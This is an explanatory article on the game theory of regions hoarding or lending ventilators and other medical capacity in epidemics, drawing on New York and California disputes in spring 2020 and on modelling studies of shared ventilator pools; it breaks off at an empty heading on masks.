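# Hoarding of medical capacity between regions in epidemics: the game theory and the institutions meant to prevent it

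## Regions, medical capacity and the terms of the game

An epidemic can leave one region short of ventilators while a neighbouring region has unused ones. On 3 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New York State had just recorded more than 500 deaths in a day and had about six days' supply of ventilators left. Governor Andrew Cuomo ordered the National Guard to collect unused ventilators and protective equipment from upstate hospitals for those in and around New York City, and promised to return the machines or pay for them. Hospitals and politicians around Buffalo, at the far end of the state, objected within hours, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Governor's ventilator order not sitting well with WNY lawmakers, hospital leaders* (2020). They expected their own peak in one to three weeks and feared that the machines would still be away when it came.

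A region here is any self-governing area that controls medical capacity, such as a country, state, province or district. Medical capacity means the equipment, beds, staff and supplies that can treat patients or protect the people who treat them. A hit region currently needs more capacity than it has, and a spared region currently has more than it needs. Sharing capacity is difficult mostly because a region spared in April may be hit in May.

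The European Union is a supranational body, an organisation above national governments with some power or duty to coordinate them. Unlike a governor, who can give orders, it could only pass on Italy's request for masks in February 2020, and no member state answered.

### Why epidemics leave capacity in the wrong place

Infections reach regions at different times and grow at different speeds, so regional peaks seldom coincide. In Spain's first wave, Madrid's hospitals came under heavier strain than Andalucía's. *Mathematical optimization models for reallocating and sharing health equipment in pandemic situations* models those two regions over 49 days to estimate how many more patients they could have treated by sharing ventilators. Before COVID-19, *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics* estimated how closely the peak weeks of ventilator demand are correlated across the eight health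 service regions of Texas. If all eight peak in the same week, a central stockpile can only divide the shortage among them, but the further apart the peaks are, the more patients each ventilator can serve.

Local owners hold most medical capacity. American hospitals keep very little spare stock, and *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November 2020* describes how the federal government sent its reserve to hard-hit areas and quickly ran out, after which states, localities and individual hospitals had to find much of their own equipment. The owners of spare equipment therefore answer to local patients. Jody Lomeo, the head of Kaleida, a Buffalo hospital group, offered to help other hospitals "but not at the expense of the community that we are accountable for".

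Few new ventilators arrive in the weeks when patients' survival depends on them, so the total is close to fixed and a hit region can get more only if another region gives some up. US hospitals had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators at the last count, in 2010, according to *National Estimates of Increase in US Mechanical Ventilator Supply* (Tsai, Orav and colleagues, 2022). In the pandemic the federal government arranged to buy up to 200,000 more, of varying quality, but manufacturers had to make them in phases. Cuomo said that the market for ventilators had "collapsed" (WBFO, *Cuomo orders upstate hospitals to give spare ventilators*, 2020).

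### What a region can lend

Ventilators, beds and staff are reusable capacity, which a region can lend and get back. Masks, gloves and drugs are consumable capacity, which the borrower uses up. The time a ventilator spends idle cannot be saved for later, so a region gives up almost nothing by lending one that comes back before the region's own peak. A region that lends masks must buy replacements, possibly when they are scarce and expensive. According to The Conversation, an N95 mask in the United States cost $0.38 before the pandemic and $5.75 on 6 April 2020.

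Types of medical capacity also differ in whether they slow the epidemic. A ventilator treats one patient at a time and does little to prevent new infections, while masks protect both the wearer and the people the wearer would have infected. *A Global Sharing Mechanism of Resources* (den Nijs, Edivaldo and colleagues, 2022) models two communities that use protective equipment. While a community has equipment in stock, each case infects fewer than one other person on average; when the stock runs out, the virus spreads at its natural rate again. A region that sends masks to a neighbour with an outbreak may thus reduce the infections that later cross its own border. This effect of one region's action on infections in another is called a spillover. It means even a selfish region can benefit from lending masks, whereas lending a ventilator brings little or no such benefit.

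Staff are the hardest capacity to lend, and often the scarcest. *Adapting hospital capacity to meet changing demands during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimated that on an ordinary day before March 2020, Britain's National Health Service had 6,757 spare ventilators and 817 spare critical-care beds, but only enough spare critical-care nurses for 642 more patients. The estimate assumes normal staffing ratios, which hospitals stretch in an emergency. Many of the idle ventilators could not have saved anyone in their own region, so lending them would have done little harm there. But a borrowed ventilator helps only if the receiving hospital has a nurse to run it.

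Lombardy, the Italian region where Europe's first large outbreak occurred, faced the same limit. *How to Surge to Face the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak*, which draws on Lombardy's experience, lists specialised staff among the biggest bottlenecks. It also warns that wearing heavy protective gear and changing it for every patient exhausts staff, and it recommends short shifts. Each nurse can therefore work fewer hours just when the wards need more.

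A region that wants to send nurses elsewhere has further problems. The nurses may catch the disease and be unable to work in either region for a while. Their licences may not be valid across the border (each American state licenses its own doctors and nurses) unless the receiving government waives the rule. They are also rarely idle, unlike a ventilator in a storeroom. While Kaleida waited for its surge, it was still caring for hundreds of cardiac, stroke, paediatric and emergency patients.

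### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are regions, such as the Buffalo area deciding whether to send machines and the New York City area asking for them. *Optimal Policies for a Pandemic* (2020) models an epidemic as a game in which each region's planner tries to keep down that region's own costs, including deaths, and those costs depend on what every other region does. It calls the game non-cooperative because regions decide separately and even compete for frontline workers and protective equipment. Treating a region as one player is a simplification, since around Buffalo a county executive, several legislators and the heads of at least two hospital systems all had a say.

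A payoff is the value a player gets from an outcome. The usual payoff in this subject is the number of lives a region saves among its own people, so lending a ventilator that would save ten patients next door and none at home is worth nothing to the lender. This assumption is harsh, and some governments seem more generous than it implies, but the examples of Oregon and Washington State are weak evidence against it. OPB's *Oregon, Washington Share Ventilators With Other States, As COVID-19 Diagnoses Climb* reported that Oregon was sending New York 140 ventilators, and PBS's *California to loan 500 ventilators to national stockpile* reported that Washington State was returning more than 400 of the 500 it had received from the federal government. Both states had concluded that they were in less danger than they had feared, so giving up the ventilators put few of their own people at risk.

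A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If two regions both keep their ventilators, and neither would save more of its own people by lending while the other does not, then keeping them is an equilibrium, regardless of how many patients die as a result.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Two regions whose epidemics peak two months apart achieve one if they lend each other the same hundred ventilators in turn and each saves more people than it would have alone. Saving the most lives overall may require changes that are not Pareto improvements. The benchmark for that goal is the central planner, an imagined authority that allocates all capacity to save as many lives as possible. The planner would move a ventilator from Buffalo to New York City whenever it would save more people there, even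 if someone in Buffalo later died for lack of it. More people would survive overall, but Buffalo would be worse off, so its hospitals would still have a reason to resist.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though all would gain if all cooperated. Two regions are in one if each saves more of its own people by keeping its ventilators, whether or not the other lends, while both would save more if both lent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* ranks the four possible results for a player as T > R > P > S. The best is to be helped without helping (T, the temptation), followed by mutual help (R, the reward), mutual refusal (P, the punishment), and helping but getting nothing back (S, the "sucker" payoff). Mutual refusal is therefore the only equilibrium.

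A stag hunt differs in one respect: mutual help is now the best result of all, above T. Cooperating is best if the other cooperates, and not cooperating is best if the other does not. Two regions are in a stag hunt if each would gladly lend to a neighbour that lends too, and each would rather keep its machines than be the only lender. With the payoffs that the encyclopedia uses for two hunters, relabelled for regions A and B (A's payoff first), the game looks like this:

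| | B lends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A lends | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both regions lend and one in which both keep their capacity. Both regions prefer the first, but they may not reach it. Region A gets 3 if it keeps, whatever B does. If A lends, it gets 4 if B also lends and 0 if B does not, so lending is the better choice only if A thinks the chance that B will lend is above three in four.

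### Two reasons for the same refusal

Idle ventilators on both sides of a border can result from a failure of cooperation or a failure of coordination. Which one it is depends on what each region would do if it were certain the other would lend. If it would still keep its machines because it gains by refusing, the failure is one of cooperation. If it would lend, the failure is one of coordination in the strict sense, and the regions lacked only trust in each other.

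A believable promise is enough to end a coordination failure, but ending a failure of cooperation requires changing the payoffs through payment, the threat of refusal next time, or an order. A guarantor, a body that promises to replace lent capacity if the borrower does not return it in time, removes the lender's risk but gives a purely selfish region no reason to lend. Cuomo's promise to return the ventilators or pay for them was a guarantee of this sort. State senator Ortt (2020) pointed out the same day, in *Per Gov. Cuomo's Executive Order on Ventilators*, that money would do no good if there were no ventilators for sale.

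The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is clearer when regions peak at different times, because they then choose one after the other. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined two farmers in this position: "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." The farmer with the later corn must help first, but the other gains nothing by returning the help once his own harvest is in. The first farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose corn. A region that has been spared so far is in the same position as the farmer with the later corn, and the game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In a sequential stag hunt, a region that has received help does best by returning it, and the first lender can foresee that, so it has reason to lend. Pure coordination failure should therefore be uncommon between regions that peak months apart and understand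 each other's interests, and a flat refusal is more likely to mean that the payoffs discourage cooperation.

People who choose at the same time trust each other less than theory suggests. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, analyse a game in which the least careful country determines how well everyone controls the virus. They show that identical countries need only coordinate, while unequal countries must also cooperate and pay those that would otherwise settle for less control. In the laboratory version, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If all pick 7, each earns 130, and a player who picks 1 earns 70 for certain. No player can gain by choosing a lower number than the rest, yet the average choice fell below 2 as the rounds went on. The experiment concerns effort against a virus, and its players had no equipment to lend, so it applies to ventilators only by analogy.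 It does show that common interests don't guarantee a good result, because one nervous player can lower it for everyone.

### Hoarding and the prudent reserve

Hoarding means keeping capacity idle in a spared region when, counting all lives equally, one would expect it to save more in a hit one. A region that keeps capacity because it can expect to save at least as many lives at home has a prudent reserve. Both look like a storeroom full of ventilators. What separates them is a calculation, and *Beyond Individual Triage* supplies the main part of it. Lend a region 100 ventilators for a month. If each patient needs a machine for two weeks and half of them survive, the machines serve 200 patients and save 100. If patients need only one week each, the same machines save 200. (The sum takes it that every one of these patients would die without a ventilator.)

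The spared region faces a chance *p* that its own wave will fill those machines during that month. Keeping them is prudent if *p* times the lives they would save at home in that wave is at least the number they would save next door. If patients in both places need two weeks each and *p* is 30 per cent, keeping the machines saves 30 people on average and lending them saves 100. A region that keeps them is then hoarding, and 70 fewer people are saved on average. If *p* is 90 per cent and patients at home need only one week each, keeping the machines saves 180 on average against 100 for lending, so keeping them is prudent. Neither percentage comes from data. In a real epidemic nobody knows *p*, so the fair test of a region's decision is what it could reasonably have believed at the time.

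By that test, the Buffalo hospitals had a better case for keeping their ventilators than the word "unused" suggests. A ventilator that took on a two-week patient in New York City on 4 April would have come free around 18 April. Lomeo's estimate of one to three weeks put the local peak between 10 and 24 April, so it could easily have come while the ventilator was on loan. Whether any ventilators were spare was also in dispute, since the county executive said that every one in the county was in use.

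Regions can also agree on the size of the reserve before anyone is ill, when neither knows which of them will need help. In the model by den Nijs and colleagues, two communities set a sharing threshold, the fraction of its full stock that each may always keep. A community that falls below the threshold asks for help, and the other sends equipment until its own stock falls to the threshold or the first community's stock recovers to it. The rule does not abolish hoarding, because a high threshold lets a region keep nearly everything.

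## Why a spared region keeps its equipment

If regions have not agreed on a sharing rule in advance, a spared region has to judge each request for help by itself. Even if it cares somewhat about its neighbour, it may refuse a loan that would save many lives, for reasons that can be written as a short inequality.

### The lending condition

Suppose a hit region asks a spared one for ventilators. Lending them will save *B* lives in the hit region. The lender loses lives only if its own wave arrives while the machines are away, which has probability *p*, and the machines are then not returned in time, which has probability *r*. If both happen, the lender loses *L* lives that the machines would have saved at home. The expected loss from lending is therefore *p* × *r* × *L*.

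Let α be the weight the lender puts on a neighbour's life against one of its own. It is 1 if the lender counts them equally and 0 if it cares only for its own people. The region lends only if

α*B* > *prL*

In an invented example, a region could lend 100 ventilators. Each would save 0.3 lives next door, or 0.3 at home if the wave came and the ventilator was there, so *B* and *L* are both 30. If *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the loan saves 30 lives next door and loses an expected 3 at home. But the region lends only if α exceeds 0.1, meaning it would accept one death among its own people to prevent ten next door. A region with an α of 0.05 refuses, and on average 27 more people die.

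The figure of 0.3 is a placeholder. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) cites an American estimate that 35,000 to 60,500 extra ventilators would avert 178,000 to 308,000 deaths in a severe influenza pandemic. That is about five deaths per machine, presumably because each machine serves many patients in turn. Using five instead of 0.3 on both sides would not change the decision, which depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*.

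Eleven upstate legislators addressed nearly every term of this inequality in a letter to Governor Cuomo on 3 April 2020, which Orleans Hub's *Several state legislators send letter to governor* (2020) reproduces. They wrote that hospitals with idle ventilators might need them within a week, which concerns *p*, and that the order did not make clear when the machines would come back, which concerns *r*. Their complaint that the order "places more value on downstate lives than upstate lives" concerns α, although upstate voters had elected them to put upstate lives first. They accepted *B*, conceding that moving the supplies would "assuredly save lives downstate".

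California Governor Gavin Newsom, by contrast, lent 500 state-owned ventilators on 6 April to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve, for New York and other hot spots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California has enough ventilators for now, Newsom says* (2020), the state's hospitals had raised their stock from 7,587 ventilators to 11,036 in a few weeks, and California did not expect its peak until May. Because *p* and *L* were both small, a modest α was enough to justify the loan.

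### Two regions that do not know which will need help

The inequality describes one region's choice. To see what happens when both regions reason this way, suppose that a wave is about to reach one of two regions, North or South, with equal chances. The spared region will have 100 idle ventilators and the same one-in-five risk of a later wave during the loan. Each region cares only about its own people, so α is 0. Each decides now whether it will lend if it is spared. The other numbers are the invented ones used above.

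If South is willing to lend, North has an even chance of receiving help worth 30 lives, which is worth 15 on average. If North is willing to lend, it has an even chance of having to do so, at an expected cost of 3, which comes to −1.5. Adding these up gives the payoffs, with North's first:

| | South lends | South keeps |
|---|---|---|
| North lends | 13.5, 13.5 | −1.5, 15 |
| North keeps | 15, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

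This is a prisoner's dilemma. North gains 1.5 by keeping its machines whatever South does, and South is in the same position. Both therefore keep their machines and get 0, when each could have had 13.5 if both had shared. Trust alone cannot solve this, because each region does better by keeping its machines even when it is sure the other will share.

The dilemma arises whenever *prL* is above zero but below *B*. If the machines were sure to come back in time, *r* would be 0, lending would cause the region no loss, and the slightest concern for the neighbour would be enough to make it lend. A larger α also removes the dilemma. Once each region counts a neighbour's life at more than a tenth of one of its own, the 15 lives that its willingness to lend saves next door outweigh the 1.5 it loses, and lending becomes the better choice whatever the other region does.

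The table also makes cooperation look easier than it is, because the regions choose before they know who will need help, when each can still hope to be the borrower. By the time a request arrives, the spared region is like Hume's farmer with the later corn. It loses 3 by lending and nothing by refusing, so a region that sincerely promised to lend in January has twice as much reason to break its word in April, unless it expects to need the same neighbour in a later wave.

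*How to Reach a Regional Cooperation Mechanism to Deal With the Epidemic* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a possible prisoner's dilemma in a different decision, in which countries in the same region choose whether to keep up their controls on the virus or restart their economies. Sharing equipment is more complicated because a region that cooperates takes a risk whose odds nobody knows.

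### Forecasting a region's own wave

In the spring of 2020 a region's estimate of *p* rested on forecasts that were often badly wrong. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State with the death counts that each team had used to build its model. Only 10.2% of the forecasts came within 10% of the count. One of the four teams, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, also forecast the need for intensive-care beds. Its forecasts for 1 April, made between 25 and 31 March, were far too high, and the true figure lay outside their margins of error, which were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April its forecasts were too low, and in late April it predicted that the state would need no intensive-care beds by mid-May.

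Forecasts for the next day were hardly better. *Learning as We Go* (2020) looked at state-by-state predictions of daily deaths, each with a range that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. The true number fell outside the range in 73% of states on 30 March, when most of those forecasts were too high, and in 67% on 31 March, when most were too low.

Errors that can go either way should leave the average *p* about unchanged. But a region that lends its machines may not get them back, while one that keeps them can still lend them next week, when it knows more. A selfish region loses nothing by waiting for better information, because the people who die in the meantime live in other regions.

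The speed of an epidemic makes waiting even more tempting. Mehrotra and colleagues noted at the start of April that confirmed American cases had been more than doubling every three days. If cases double every three days, they grow about 25-fold during a two-week loan. A county can have almost no patients when it lends its ventilators and full hospitals when they are due back. A forecast that puts the wave six days too late will underestimate the cases on a given day by a factor of four. The upstate legislators added that they could not tell how far their own epidemic had progressed, because the state had directed almost all its tests downstate.

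Forecasting remained poor the following winter, when modellers had far more data. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2024) tested models of hospital use against the waves in eight states. Some models showed no peak. The others put the peak too early about as often as too late, and their estimates of its size were typically off by about 50%, more often too low than too high. A region that knows this has a fair reason to plan for more patients than the forecast shows, and so to lend less equipment.

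### Getting the machines back

A week before Cuomo's order, Ernesto Stein, an economist then at the Inter-American Development Bank, recognized that a state lending ventilators might not get them back when it needed them. Stein (2020), in *A Sharing Economy for Mechanical Ventilators*, compared Montana, which had reported 45 cases, with New York, which had 20,800. Montana probably had ventilators to spare. Fire departments lend each other crews and engines across state lines, but fires seldom break out everywhere at once, so the lender can usually manage without them. New York would have to promise to return the ventilators if Montana's epidemic turned out worse than expected, even in the middle of its own crisis. Unless Montana believed that promise, Stein wrote, it would keep its machines, "And for good reason!"

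Even an honest borrower may return machines late. Mehrotra and colleagues report that, according to doctors in Italy, critical COVID-19 patients often needed a ventilator for 15 to 20 days. If a borrower puts a new patient on a machine on the tenth day of a two-week loan, it can return the machine on time only by taking it from someone who still needs it. A selfish borrower that is still short of machines would not return them at all. The lender should then set *r* at 1, which doubles the α needed for a loan in the invented example from 0.1 to 0.2.

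Cuomo tried to lower *r* by promising to return the ventilators. He also gave his "personal word" that he would pay for any that did not come back, according to Orleans Hub's *Governor says state will take excess ventilators from upstate hospitals*, but payment would not reduce *L*, the patients who go without a machine in the meantime. Newsom made return a condition of the loan ("These are lent. They are not given"). California's borrower was the federal reserve, which could draw on other states if California called the machines in, so the promise to return them was easier to believe than one from New York alone.

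### Leaders answer for deaths at home

Governors, county executives and hospital directors decide for their regions, and patients in New York City do not vote in California. A leader who lends machines will have to answer for any later death at home that they might have prevented, and will get little credit at home for the lives saved elsewhere. This raises *L* as the leader sees it and lowers α. If a leader considers a death that follows a loan twice as bad as any other death at home, the threshold in the invented example again doubles to 0.2.

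Newsom's loan caused controversy in California almost at once. On the day he announced it, local leaders in Santa Clara County, one of the worst-hit parts of the state, were offering $1,000 for each used ventilator. Three days later, Chen (2020) reported in *Controversy in California after governor sends 500 ventilators back to national stockpile* that Riverside County had asked the state for 500 ventilators in March and been refused without explanation. Riverside still had 305 of its 512 ventilators free, but it expected to run out by 26 April. "We do not want to be another New York," said Kevin Jeffries, a county supervisor. Newsom replied that California's hospitals were using only about 32% of their ventilators and that the state could move its own reserve to any county within hours.

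Objections of this kind were bipartisan in New York too. Two days after Cuomo's order, officials of both parties from the Hudson Valley and nearby counties wrote that the upstate peak was "around the corner" (New York State Senate, *Joint Statement in Response to Governor Cuomo's Executive Order*, 2020). They said they were ready to help, but not by giving up ventilators now.

Leaders seem more certain than the evidence warrants that voters punish them for local deaths. *When Disaster Meets Relief* (Alexander, Kriner and Reeves, 2025) uses county data and a national survey to study the 2020 presidential election. Voters with more personal exposure to COVID-19 deaths were less likely to support President Trump, and voters whose communities received more federal relief were more likely to. As relief to a community grew, the penalty for deaths shrank and eventually vanished. Both effects were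 strongest among independents. If receiving relief makes voters more supportive of a leader, sending equipment away seems likely to do the opposite, but the study covers a president handing out relief, not a governor lending ventilators.

The earlier studies that Alexander and colleagues review found mixed effects of epidemics on support for incumbents. Mexico's governing party lost votes because of the 2009 swine flu outbreaks. The 1918 influenza hurt the Democrats only slightly in that year's midterm elections and not at all by 1920. Some studies found that Trump lost support where more people had died, and at least one found that he gained it. Still, leaders act on the penalty they expect, and politicians expect a large one. Trump's pollster blamed his defeat on voters' unhappiness with his handling of the pandemic.

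Leaders may also underrate how much their voters care about outsiders. In Germany, more people preferred sharing COVID-19 vaccine doses with other countries than preferred keeping them at home, according to *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Almost one in five had no view, so the balance could have shifted either way, and it's easier to be generous in a survey than when the local hospital is filling up. But the result gives some reason to doubt that voters' α is near zero, and Newsom, at least, defended his loan as a moral duty. He also said other states would help California if "the tables were turned", according to the California Governor's Office's *California to Send 500 State-Owned Ventilators to the National Stockpile* (2020).

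### Hiding what is spare

The analysis so far has assumed that the size of the idle stock is common knowledge. In practice the owner reports it, and how much the owner may have to give up depends on that report. Cuomo said that he would take 20% of the ventilators that hospitals were not using. A hospital with 50 idle ventilators would then lose ten, but only six if it said that 20 of them were needed for patients expected next week. That statement would be hard to disprove, since a hospital that expects a surge has a real claim to some of its idle machines.

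Isla Globus-Harris, an economist at Colgate University, saw the same incentive in the federal government's habit of taking supplies that states and hospitals had ordered. In Colgate University's *A plan to stop hoarding through resource sharing*, she says this could create "a perverse incentive to hide supplies". She names no hospital that did so, and successful hiding would leave little evidence. Riverside County officials did worry that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would take the 330 ventilators they were bidding $12 million for.

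Hiding spare ventilators keeps those machines out of use and also makes other regions more cautious about lending. Each region sees fewer spares in the system than there are and concludes that it could not replace its own if it lent them. Hit regions are tempted to exaggerate their need, because a larger stated need brings more help. A spared region that suspects exaggeration will discount *B*.

### When keeping is the right decision

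Local officials who refuse to lend usually say that they are keeping a sensible reserve, and sometimes they are right. One way to check is to compare their decision with a central planner's. For the planner α is 1, so keeping the machines is best only if *prL* is greater than *B*, or *p* is greater than *B*/(*rL*). With the invented numbers, *B*/(*rL*) is 30/15, or 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the planner would lend the machines even if the lender's own wave were certain to come.

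If a ventilator saves as many lives next door as at home, no forecast of a later wave can justify keeping it, because the neighbour's patients need it now and the lender's may never need it. Keeping a reserve can be right only if a machine would save more lives at home than next door, for example because patients at home need it for less time or the neighbour cannot make full use of it. The table gives some invented cases, with *B* and *L* per machine.

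| Case | *B* | *L* | *r* | A region with α = 0.1 keeps if *p* is above | The planner keeps if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal need, even chance of late return | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | never |
| Equal need, machines never back in time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | never |
| Patients at home need a machine for half as long | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour uses one machine in three | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

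When *p* lies between the values in the last two columns, the region refuses to lend but the planner would have lent, so the refusal is hoarding. The gap is wide in every row. In the third row, a region that keeps its machines at a 30% chance of a wave is hoarding, but one that keeps them at 60% is not. The planner's figures are also slightly too low, because when a machine comes back late, it is usually because a patient still needed it to stay alive, and the table doesn't count that patient.

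Upstate New York's best defence is the case in the last row, where a neighbour leaves machines idle because it has no nurses to run them or has overestimated its needs. New York State overestimated. On 22 March Cuomo showed a projection that the state could need 110,000 hospital beds, about twice what it had. At the peak in early April, fewer than 19,000 COVID-19 patients were in hospital, according to ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus*. The gap arose partly because early data had suggested that more than 11 people would go to hospital for each one who died, when the true ratio was nearer four. Hospitals also emptied beds by cancelling operations, and far fewer people than usual came to emergency rooms. Upstate hospitals could not have known all this on 3 April. But a hospital director who suspected that some of the requested ventilators would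 sit unused in New York City, and who expected a local peak within three weeks, had a respectable argument for keeping them. The legislators made a weaker argument, because they conceded that the machines would save lives downstate and based their case on the coming wave.

A region may also lend some of its idle ventilators and keep the rest, because *p* is not the same for every machine. A mild wave would use the first few, and only a severe one would use the last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region has 100 idle machines and the chance that its wave will need at least *n* of them is 1 − *n*/100. The tenth machine then has a 90% chance of being needed and the ninetieth a 10% chance. With *r* at 0.5 and equal need on both sides, a region with an α of 0.1 lends every machine whose *p* is below 0.2, which is the last 20. This happens to be the same share of idle stock that Cuomo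 wanted. If the region is sure that the machines won't return in time, it lends only ten.

Mehrotra and colleagues build a cruder reserve into their model of a federal agency that moves ventilators between states. Each state sets aside the share of its stock that it will never lend, plus another 1.5 ventilators for every patient who needs one. A state with 1,000 usable ventilators that is willing to lend a quarter of them can send 100 if it has 100 patients. With 200 patients it sends none, although 800 of its machines are idle, because the two deductions add up to 1,050. The modellers chose these margins to represent what a cautious state might insist on keeping and did not derive them from lives saved, so the margins are little help in deciding how much a state should keep.

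A region that doubts its neighbour's figures can also lend in instalments, sending each new batch only once patients are using the last one. This keeps *B* close to its full value for each machine that leaves and lets the lender update its estimate of *p* before every batch. It works only if machines can arrive before patients deteriorate and the borrower honestly reports how many it is using.

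## How much a shared pool of equipment could save

One refused loan may lead to a few dozen deaths. To estimate the effect of refusals across a whole country, modellers compare regions that rely on their own stocks with regions that draw on a common pool. The benefit of pooling depends mostly on when each region's demand peaks. If two regions each need 100 ventilators at their peak, they need 200 between them when the peaks coincide, so pooling doesn't help, but 100 machines can serve both in turn if the waves never overlap.

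### When the peaks partly overlap

Suppose one region's need rises by 20 ventilators a week, reaches 100 in the fifth week and then falls at the same pace. A second region goes through an identical wave some weeks later. Each owns 70 machines. Without sharing, each region is 10 machines short in the week before its peak, 30 short in the peak week and 10 short in the week after. That makes 50 ventilator-weeks of shortage per region (one machine missing for one week is one ventilator-week), or 100 in all.

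| Weeks between the peaks | Machines a pool needs to cover everyone | Shortage if the regions pool their 140 machines (ventilator-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 180 | 80 |
| 2 | 160 | 60 |
| 3 | 140 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 100 | 0 |

A three-week gap between the peaks is enough for sharing to remove the shortage, even though the waves still overlap for six weeks. But the regions have to lend without keeping a reserve. In the fifth week, the first region needs 30 extra machines. The second region has 40 patients of its own by then, and its need is growing by 20 a week. It has exactly 30 idle machines and has to lend them all, three weeks before its own peak.

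Pooling loses much of its benefit when regions lend cautiously. If each region keeps 1.5 machines for every patient (the margin that Mehrotra and colleagues assumed for American states), pooling cuts the shortage only from 100 ventilator-weeks to 60. If neither region lends until its own peak has passed, the shortage falls to 50, and all of the remaining shortage is in the region hit first.

Some real peaks were much further apart than this. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Risk Management*, imagine an alliance of New York, Florida and California. New York's cases peaked in April 2020 and those of the other two in July and August, so equipment could have gone to New York in spring and to the other two in summer. But Florida and California peaked together, so they could have done little for each other, and New York's spare machines would have had to cover both.

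### Ventilators in the United States in spring 2020

Mehrotra and colleagues applied the idea to the whole United States in early April 2020. In their model, the regions are the states and the planning periods are the 70 days from 23 March to 31 May. FEMA, the central agency, starts with 20,000 ventilators and receives newly made ones, 100 a day at first and 300 a day from mid-April. Each day it can send ventilators to a state or take them back.

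Nobody knows how many patients will need a machine, so the model treats that number as random. The agency's plan should

minimise E[ Σ max(0, *d* − *y*) ]

where *d* is the number of COVID-19 patients who need a ventilator in a given state on a given day, *y* is the number of ventilators the state has for them, Σ adds up all states and days, and E is the average over the possible epidemics. In words, the agency tries to make the expected number of patient-days without a ventilator as small as possible. The maximum with zero means that spare machines in Ohio do not cancel a shortage in New York. Every state's patients count equally, so the agency is a central planner, except that it has to respect each state's limits on lending.

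Those limits depend on the margin of 1.5 machines per patient and two settings: the share of its ventilators that a state keeps for people with other illnesses, and the share of the rest that it will release to others. A state that releases nothing still returns machines borrowed from the agency once it no longer needs them.

Mehrotra and colleagues based demand on IHME's forecasts of 26 March, which gave a range. They defined four cases and drew 24 random scenarios for each. In the table's "average" case, demand has a 25% chance of falling in the top quarter of the range, and in the "severe" case it has a 75% chance. The entries are expected shortages in ventilator-days over the whole period.

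| Kept for other patients | Demand | States release none | States release 25% | States release 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | severe | 303 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | average | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | severe | 2,001 | 2,073 | 32 |
| 75% | average | 2,877 | 3,197 | 2,337 |
| 75% | severe | 28,530 | 26,990 | 24,828 |

In two rows the shortage is larger when states may release up to 25% than when they release nothing. That cannot be right, because states allowed to release 25% could still release nothing. In many of these runs the software hit a one-hour time limit and returned the best plan it had found, so differences of a few hundred mean little.

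Sharing almost eliminates the severe shortage when states keep 60% of their machines for other patients, but cuts it by only 13% when they keep 75%. The limits on lending explain part of this. A state that owns 1,000 ventilators, keeps 750 for other patients and will release half the rest stops lending once it has 84 COVID-19 patients on machines, even though 166 of the remaining 250 are idle. The scenarios also limit the savings, because each one takes every state from the same part of its forecast range, so an epidemic that is worse than expected is worse everywhere. Sharing then helps only because states peak on different dates. A pool would have saved more if some states had fared better than forecast while others fared worse.

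The absolute totals are unreliable. In a later revision of the study, the estimated severe shortage without sharing rose to about 232,000 ventilator-days, eight times the first figure, and the number of machines missing on the worst day rose from about 2,700 to 17,200. If each patient needs a machine for two weeks and half survive, 232,000 ventilator-days would save about 8,300 lives.

Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020), in *From predictions to prescriptions*, reached a more hopeful result with their own forecasts. They ran their model on 15 April and found that the country had more ventilators than COVID-19 patients would need, but some were in the wrong places. States could remove the shortages by sharing ventilators, even without the federal reserve, and none would have to share more than 10% of its supply at any time. Under the plan, most of the transferred machines would go from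 Ohio, Pennsylvania and North Carolina to New York and New Jersey, and most would move early. Unlike Mehrotra and colleagues, the team took one forecast as given, with a buffer for the worst case. That makes the plan look easier than it would have been for officials who did not know which forecast to believe.

Chicago Booth's *States Could Save Lives by Sharing Ventilators with Each Other* reports estimates by Dan Adelman, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school. Under expected demand, almost 27,000 people would have died for lack of a ventilator if the federal reserve had stayed in storage. Releasing it once would have saved about 9,000 of them, and moving the same machines on as needs changed would have saved about 5,000 more. Adelman also modelled states sharing the machines their hospitals owned. Across the range of possible demand, the full pool saved 7,000 to 28,000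 lives and the single release saved 6,000 to 14,000, so moving machines around saved about 1,000 to 14,000 more.

Adelman assumed that no state would give up a ventilator until its own cases had peaked. Under this realistic rule, a state hit early, like New York, gets nothing from states that have not yet peaked, so sharing mostly saves lives in places hit later. Like Mehrotra and colleagues, Adelman relied on IHME's forecasts. IHME's early forecasts of intensive-care demand in New York were far too high, so both estimates probably overstate the shortage and the lives that a pool could have saved.

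### Masks need time between the waves

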